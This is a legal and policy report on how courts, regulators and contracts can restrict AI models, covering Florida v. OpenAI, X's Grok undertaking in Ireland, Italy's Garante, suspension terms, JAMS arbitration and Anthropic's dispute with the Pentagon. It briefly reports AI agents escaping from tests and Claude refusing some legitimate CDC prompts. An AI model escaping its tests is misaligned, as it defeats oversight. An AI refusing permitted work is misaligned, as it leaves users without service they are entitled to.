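A US court has already blocked OpenAI from using a feature name, without unusual delay. Cameo, which sells personalised videos from celebrities, sued over a feature called "cameo" in OpenAI's video generator, Sora. At a hearing in November 2025, Judge Eumi Lee said she was inclined to grant a temporary restraining order and would rule within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Inclined to Ban OpenAI’s Use of ‘Cameo’ in Sora Suit* (2025). Three months later she granted a preliminary injunction that lasts while the case continues (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026)).

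A judge can compare two names without an expert, and OpenAI could obey by renaming a feature. In Highlands County, the judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's next models are likely to cause serious harm. Neither side's experts have been cross-examined, and the companies are still investigating many of the incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have done any real-world damage. An agent that escapes from a test and does little may do something worse next time, but *Winter* requires harm to be likely, not just possible. OpenAI's own disclosures about Hugging Face are better evidence than press reports, since the company can hardly deny them.

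OpenAI has made a version of this objection before. In 2025 a man in Hawaii asked a federal judge to bar the company from operating in the state, and OpenAI replied that his claims about the future harms of AI did not amount to an injury (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). A state suing under its own consumer law is in a much better position than a private citizen, and Florida alleges deaths that have already happened, but its request about new models still concerns future harm.

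Whether OpenAI is legally responsible for those deaths is also unsettled. In three federal lawsuits over the university shooting, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's defective-product claim fails, but that argument does little to counter the claim that OpenAI misled its customers.

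Free speech is a more general obstacle. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one plaintiff is contesting the company's reliance on the First Amendment. OpenAI could invoke it here too, particularly against an order that forbids a chatbot to write "I". In August 2025 Uthmeier lost on similar grounds when a federal judge refused him a temporary injunction against Snapchat because the Florida law on children's social media accounts was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). That loss may count for less now, because in November 2025 an appeals court let Florida enforce the same law while a related case continued.

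A judge would also have to write an order OpenAI could follow. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the request as one for "third-party guardrails", but someone would have to decide who the third party is, what it should test and what counts as passing. A specialist regulator could work that out over several months and revise it. A county judge with a full docket would have to supervise the research of one of the world's largest AI developers and hold a hearing whenever the two sides disagreed about a safeguard.

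The request about minors is easier to write down but awkward to carry out. OpenAI controls its servers and can block an account in seconds, but it would have to know which users are under 18 and in Florida, and some will lie. Anthropic had the same kind of problem in June with users' nationality and cut everyone off. A judge weighing hardship would have to consider whether OpenAI might cut off adults in Florida too, and what a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework would lose.

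The judge could still grant part of Uthmeier's motion. An order about advertising or young children's data would be much easier to justify than one about new models, but it would do nothing about rogue agents.

### Ireland: two days in the High Court

The Irish case began with a narrower request. X's European business is based in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead supervisor under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. On 7 May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It did not let users opt out until July, and talks with the DPC did not stop the training.

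The DPC can ban a company from using personal data, but normally only after a formal inquiry. In a cross-border case, it must also show its draft decision to the other European regulators concerned before issuing a ban. The whole process can take years. If the DPC considers that people's rights need urgent protection, section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets it take the quicker route of asking the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of their data.

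Lawyers for Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) were in court on 6 August. X called the order the DPC was seeking unwarranted and overbroad, but on 8 August it undertook to stop training Grok on the posts it had collected from users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently, and the DPC ended the case.

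Grok stayed online for European users during the dispute because the undertaking covered only one use of one set of data. The undertaking also came three months after the training had started, and a promise to stop using data does not by itself remove what a model has already learned from it.

X gave way in two days, but a company that chose to fight would have filed evidence and asked for time to prepare. The High Court never decided whether the training was lawful, and the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok only in April 2025, eight months after the undertaking. In that respect the undertaking worked as an interim measure should, by stopping the disputed conduct before anyone had decided who was right.

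The threat of a court order probably helped. A party that breaks an undertaking to a court is in contempt, just as if it had broken an order. X's European company and its managers were in Dublin, where a judge could punish a breach. X also gave up fairly little, since it kept its chatbot, its users and the posts of everyone outside Europe.

### Italy: a regulator that needed no judge

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the same EU regulation and has acted against several chatbots without going to court. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

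Like the Irish undertaking, this was formally an order about data, but the Garante applied it to all of OpenAI's processing, and a hosted chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. Italian officials met the company on 5 April and published a list of conditions the following week. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, after adding an age check and giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

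The Garante could act alone partly because OpenAI did not yet have an EU headquarters. If it had, the regulator in the country where it was based would normally have taken the lead, and the Garante could have imposed only a provisional measure lasting up to three months.

The order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went less well. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and where they kept it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data at once.

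DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. People who had already installed it could keep it, and the chatbot's website reportedly still opened in Italy afterward. So new downloads more or less stopped, but the Garante did not get a shutdown. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so an Italian company could run them on its own machines without sending any data to China. That would have resolved the Garante's privacy complaint, but the order would have been almost useless if the complaint had been that the model itself was dangerous.

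OpenAI and DeepSeek received similar orders from the same authority. OpenAI wanted European customers and expected to be fined if it refused, while DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy. A court order would probably not have changed DeepSeek's response, just as one did not change EuroChem's.

### What a judge adds

The main difference for a company is when it gets to argue. In Italy, OpenAI had to take ChatGPT offline first and discuss the reasons afterwards, as Anthropic did with its models in June 2026. In Florida, OpenAI can argue its case before anything happens. That protects the company and its users from losing a service because an official misunderstood the technology. But if Uthmeier is right about the danger, Floridians remain exposed to it during the months the case takes.

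A judge is also independent of the official who wants the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assessed the danger, issued the restriction and decided when to lift it, whereas Uthmeier has to convince someone who had no part in bringing the case. This independence matters more when an official targets a single company, because a court can examine Pusateri's complaint about being singled out. Other states and developers would also learn from a reasoned ruling the limits of what consumer law can do about AI. Nobody got an equivalent answer about export controls after Legion dropped its lawsuit.

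Courts can also issue an order before hearing the other side and hear it soon afterwards, as an emergency arbitrator can under the newer rules. A federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notice. It normally lasts no more than 14 days, the same limit as SIAC's preliminary order. Florida's rules allow an injunction without notice if sworn evidence shows that the harm would happen before the other side could be heard. If the other side asks the judge to lift the injunction, the judge must hear that request within five days.

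Uthmeier does not seem to have used that procedure. Axios first reported that he had asked for an "emergency" injunction, then corrected the word to "temporary". He may have doubted that he could prove harm within days, particularly after OpenAI paused its most advanced training. But it is difficult to argue to a judge that a company's models are too dangerous to develop without asking for an urgent hearing.

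## Developer against customer: suspending a model under a contract

Florida's attorney general needs a judge's order to restrict OpenAI's models. OpenAI can cut off a business customer in minutes, because its contract allows this and the model runs on servers it controls. A customer that disagrees has to persuade an arbitrator, or sometimes a judge, to order the service restored. If the customer runs the model on its own servers, the developer needs the order instead, and may have the same trouble enforcing it that Amazon had in India.

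### What the standard contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on Claude. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the law or Anthropic's usage policy, that the service is under attack or at risk, or that the law forbids Anthropic to provide the service. It may also suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is solved, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

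When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, illegality as a ground for suspension covered its foreign customers. It fit American customers less well, since the Commerce Department still allowed Anthropic to serve them.

The list does not clearly include a developer's own doubts about its model's safety. A "risk to" the service most naturally means a threat such as a hacking attack, not a danger the service poses to others. If a hospital followed every rule but Claude misread drug charts, Anthropic would have to rely on another term of the contract. It could end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It could probably also withdraw the model for everyone, because it does not promise uninterrupted service.

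OpenAI gave itself a broader power in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. It may suspend a customer when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the agreement, or when suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". That term covers any use of the service that could reasonably result in a "credible risk of harm" to a third party, which would include a patient. OpenAI may act without notice where reasonably necessary, but in an emergency it must try to keep the suspension narrow. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by a contract-tracking service, indicates that the current version, dated January 2026, keeps three similar grounds.

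Google's policy for its generative AI services, which ConductAtlas also quotes, lets the company suspend users who violate its rules. In severe or repeated cases, the company may suspend a user's whole Google account, which could also cut off access to other Google services.

Anthropic and OpenAI both send most disputes with business customers to arbitration. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal talks before either side can go to a single arbitrator. The arbitrator sits in San Francisco under the rules of JAMS, a US company that administers arbitrations, or in Dublin under UNCITRAL's arbitration rules if the customer is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires 60 days of talks and then a single arbitrator under the rules of another US company, National Arbitration and Mediation. According to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory binding arbitration for all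 Disputes*, 197 of the 343 platforms it follows have clauses of this kind.

The two contracts differ more on going to court. Anthropic's arbitration section does not limit either side "from seeking equitable relief", which includes injunctions. OpenAI's agreement exempts from arbitration only requests to stop unauthorised use or abuse of its services, or to stop infringement of intellectual property. Either side can use that exemption, but it mostly helps OpenAI, because a customer that has lost its service is not trying to stop anyone misusing it.

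Such a customer may still be able to go to court. California law governs both companies' contracts with American customers, and the state's arbitration statute lets a party ask a judge for temporary protection if the arbitrator's award might otherwise come too late to help.

An emergency arbitrator is also of little help to a customer that must first negotiate for 45 or 60 days. Anthropic's customers can argue that the clause on equitable relief overrides this waiting period because that clause applies to the whole section on disputes. OpenAI's agreement has no such general exception, so a customer that needs urgent relief would do better to start with a judge.

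### Emergency relief under the JAMS rules for AI disputes

JAMS has separate rules for AI disputes, and the current version took effect on 14 June 2024 (JAMS, 2024). They apply when the parties choose them, or when an AI-related dispute reaches JAMS and the parties have not chosen other rules. Anthropic's contract specifies JAMS's general commercial rules instead. This makes little difference in an emergency, because JAMS describes the emergency procedures in the two sets of rules as generally consistent.

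A party that cannot wait for an arbitrator writes to JAMS and to its opponent, explaining what order it wants and why the matter is urgent. JAMS appoints an emergency arbitrator, in most cases within 24 hours. Within two business days, or as soon as practicable, the arbitrator sets a timetable that gives everyone a reasonable opportunity to be heard. JAMS's rules set no deadline for the decision, while SIAC, which handled Amazon's case, allows 14 days.

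The applicant must show that it is entitled to the order and that "immediate loss or damage" will result without it. The rule does not specify whose loss counts. Unlike the Model Law, it does not require the arbitrator to weigh the harm on both sides, although an arbitrator could do so when deciding whether the applicant is entitled to relief. The arbitrator may require the applicant to provide security, and can change the decision only if circumstances have changed.

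Nothing in this procedure is specific to AI. It has no equivalent of SIAC's preliminary order, because the applicant must certify that it has notified the other parties or explain its efforts to do so. The parties can opt out of emergency relief, so anyone buying an AI service needs to check whether the contract does this.

### An invented dispute between a developer and a hospital

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in California uses a model to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The developer's tests then show that the model sometimes misses a combination that harms people with kidney disease. The developer wants the hospital to stop using the model until the flaw is fixed. The hospital's pharmacists have compared the model's warnings with their records and believe that patients are safer with the model than without it.

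The contract entitles the developer to suspend use of the model if it reasonably believes the model endangers patients. Disputes go to arbitration under the JAMS AI rules, and either side can ask for emergency relief immediately.

Day 0 is the day the developer decides the model is unsafe, and whichever side needs an order asks for one that day. The first two steps in the table follow the JAMS rules. For the later steps, which have no time limit, the table uses the pace of Microsoft's case against Yahoo, where the emergency order took 18 days and a judge confirmed it seven days later. SIAC's limits would bring the order forward to about day 15.

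| | Developer hosts the model | Hospital runs its own licensed copy | Anyone can download the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | Developer switches the model off; hospital asks for an order to restore it | Hospital keeps using the model; developer asks for an order to stop | Developer publishes a warning and asks for an order against this hospital |
| Day 1 | JAMS appoints an emergency arbitrator | The same | The same, if the hospital has agreed to arbitrate |
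| Day 3 | Arbitrator sets a timetable | The same | The same |
| About day 18 | Arbitrator decides whether to restore the service | Arbitrator decides whether the hospital must stop | Arbitrator decides whether this hospital must stop |
| About day 25, if the loser disobeys | Court orders the developer to restore the service | Court orders the hospital to stop | Court orders this hospital to stop; other copies keep running |

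### If the developer hosts the model

The developer suspends the model on day 0 without asking anyone. The hospital's staff go back to checking prescriptions by other means, and the hospital has to bring the case.

The hospital may lose even if its pharmacists are right. Under this contract the arbitrator has to decide whether the developer's *belief* was reasonable, which is easier to establish than that the model is in fact dangerous. A developer with a worrying test result will usually be able to show that. The hospital's best chance may be to ask for partial restoration, for example only for patients with healthy kidneys, for whom the developer has found no problem.

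Once a judge had confirmed the arbitrator's order to restore the service, a developer that still refused would risk contempt, as Yahoo did. But the judge could not easily restore the service without the developer's help, because only the developer or its cloud company can run the model.

Delay also helps the developer. Fable 5 was offline for nearly nineteen days, so an emergency order on the timetable above would have arrived at about the same time as Anthropic's fix. Many suspensions of hosted models will end before an arbitrator rules on whether they were justified.

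### If the hospital runs the model

Here the developer, like an arbitrator, can tell the hospital to stop using the model but can't force it to. The hospital may be breaking its contract by carrying on, but the model keeps answering doctors' questions. Even if the arbitrator rules for the developer on day 18, the model stays in use unless the hospital obeys or a court steps in.

The developer may also struggle to prove its case, because it probably cannot see how the hospital uses the model. The people at risk are patients, who are not parties to the contract, so the hospital could argue that the developer itself faces no immediate loss. The developer could answer that the JAMS rule refers to "loss or damage" without saying whose, and that it might have to pay if a patient died. An arbitrator would be unlikely to ignore a danger to patients on such a technical ground, but the hospital could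 keep using the model while the two sides argued the point.

After the order, the developer would need a way to check that the hospital had complied, because a copy of the weights could remain in a backup.

Most hospitals would obey an arbitrator long before day 25. They have regulators and insurers, and a hospital that kept using a model after its maker had called it dangerous would risk serious liability if a patient was then harmed. A written warning from the developer may therefore be more effective than the arbitrator's order. The timetable matters for a customer that is sure the developer is wrong, or that would lose a lot of money by stopping.

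A developer could avoid the problem by requiring the software to obtain a new electronic licence every few days and refusing to renew it in an emergency. That would give the developer almost the same power as hosting the model. It would also remove one of the main reasons for a customer to run its own copy.

### If anyone can download the model

Suppose instead that the hospital downloaded an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use. The licence contains no arbitration clause, and the copyright permission it grants is irrevocable. Without another contract, the developer has no right to make the hospital stop using the model and cannot ask an arbitrator to order it to stop.

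The hospital might also have bought technical support from the developer, under a contract like the one above. The developer could then get an order against this hospital on the same timetable as before, and a court could enforce it. But other hospitals may have downloaded the same weights without signing anything, and neither party can recall those copies. The developer can publish a warning on day 0, but each user decides whether to act on it.

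The hospital can switch off its own copy at any time, whoever made the model. For open-weight models, a duty on the hospital to suspend use is therefore more useful than a right for the developer to suspend it. The EU will impose such a duty on organisations that use high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, resembles the case of the hospital that runs its own copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's contract terms forbade using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.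 Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically or see directly how the department used the model, so it had to rely on the department's promise to follow them.

While the restrictions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. But in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses".

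Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply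 Claude without the restrictions.

These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. They make more sense as two ways to end Anthropic's say in how the military used its model.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

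### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court, so the company had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred federal agencies from carrying out the president's directive and barred the department from enforcing Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation. Lin required a bond of only $100 and delayed the injunction for seven days.

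Her order did not require the department to use Claude and expressly left it free to move to another developer by lawful means. The hospital in the example would have the same freedom, since a customer can almost always stop using a model it no longer trusts. The dispute was about whether the government could also punish the developer and keep other companies from dealing with it.

The second designation rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic asked that court to put the designation on hold. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that three judges refused on 8 April, although they thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, they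 weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital AI during an armed conflict.

Irreparable harm therefore did not win Anthropic a stay. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in the Navy's sonar case.

Lin gave her final decision in the first case on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had broken the statute it relied on. The government had originally argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to its models after deployment. By August it had largely abandoned that argument, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody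 can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under the other statute, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law. It accepted that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models could be part of that risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarise Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning as leaving the Secretary to balance the risks of a new technology.

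The rulings' factual findings are easier to reconcile than their results. A developer that cannot access a deployed model still trains the next version and can shape what that version will refuse to do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered a milder form of this in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. But the episode shows that a developer can restrict a customer's use of a model without suspending it.

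However, every AI developer has influence of that kind, including the ones the department prefers. The government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other models therefore weakens the case for singling out Anthropic. The majority's answer depends on deference to the Secretary. If the law lets him decide which supplier the military can trust, judges do not have to agree with his decision. That is a good reason to let him change suppliers, but a weaker one for letting him keep contractors from using Claude on defence work, because that burden falls on companies that had no dispute with Anthropic.

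Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The court does not appear to have decided on the petition by early December.

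The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, 23 days before the appeals court ruled. Without a stay, even a victory would have come after the department's deadline for replacing the model.

### Whether a developer should be able to switch a customer off

The strongest reason to give developers this power is that they may learn of a danger before a particular hospital has seen a single case. They test their models more thoroughly than any hospital can and hear about failures from all their customers. If a developer had to wait 18 days for an arbitrator, patients would be exposed to the danger in the meantime. Amodei made a related argument to the Pentagon, telling officials that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not questioning the military's expertise in running its own operations.

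A developer that suspends a customer is judging its own case, and some of its reasons have nothing to do with safety, as Anthropic's clause about rising costs shows. The developer also pays little if it suspends a customer by mistake. Under the Model Law, by contrast, a party that obtains an interim measure it should not have had must pay for the damage. Anthropic's terms exclude any liability for a suspension, and separately cap its liability under the contract, in most cases, at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

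Customers may also have no backup. Losing drafting software for a week would inconvenience a law firm, but a hospital that has reorganised its pharmacy around a model may no longer have enough staff to do the checks by hand. Switching the model off could then hurt more patients than leaving it on, and the hospital is better placed than the developer to judge whether it would.

The military is the hardest case. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw partway through. But this objection is to remote shutdown, which Anthropic could not carry out on Claude Gov. It applies less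 directly to a written promise about two kinds of use, because a promise cannot stop the software during an operation. A promise can still create uncertainty if officers disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and the department had a legitimate interest in resolving that before it signed.

On balance, developers of hosted models should keep the right to suspend first, because a customer can usually recover from a mistaken suspension, while a missed danger may kill someone. But the contract should make the developer answer for its decision. It should name danger to people as a ground for suspension, which Anthropic's terms do not clearly do, and require the developer to give its reasons and offer an earlier version of the model where that is safe. The customer should be able to go to an emergency arbitrator at once, without 45 or 60 days of talks, and be compensated for at least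 the cost of a temporary replacement if the developer had no reasonable basis for acting. This liability could make developers hesitate in a real emergency, but capping the compensation and requiring none for reasonable mistakes would limit that effect.

Customers that cannot tolerate any interruption should run their own copies and accept the conditions that come with them. The contract could require such a customer to stop for a few days as soon as it receives a written warning, and require the developer to start an arbitration within that time or lose the right to require the stop. The arbitrator's first decision would then be simple, because it would depend on whether the developer had given the warning, not on whether the model was safe. A court would still have to enforce that decision against a customer that refused to stop.
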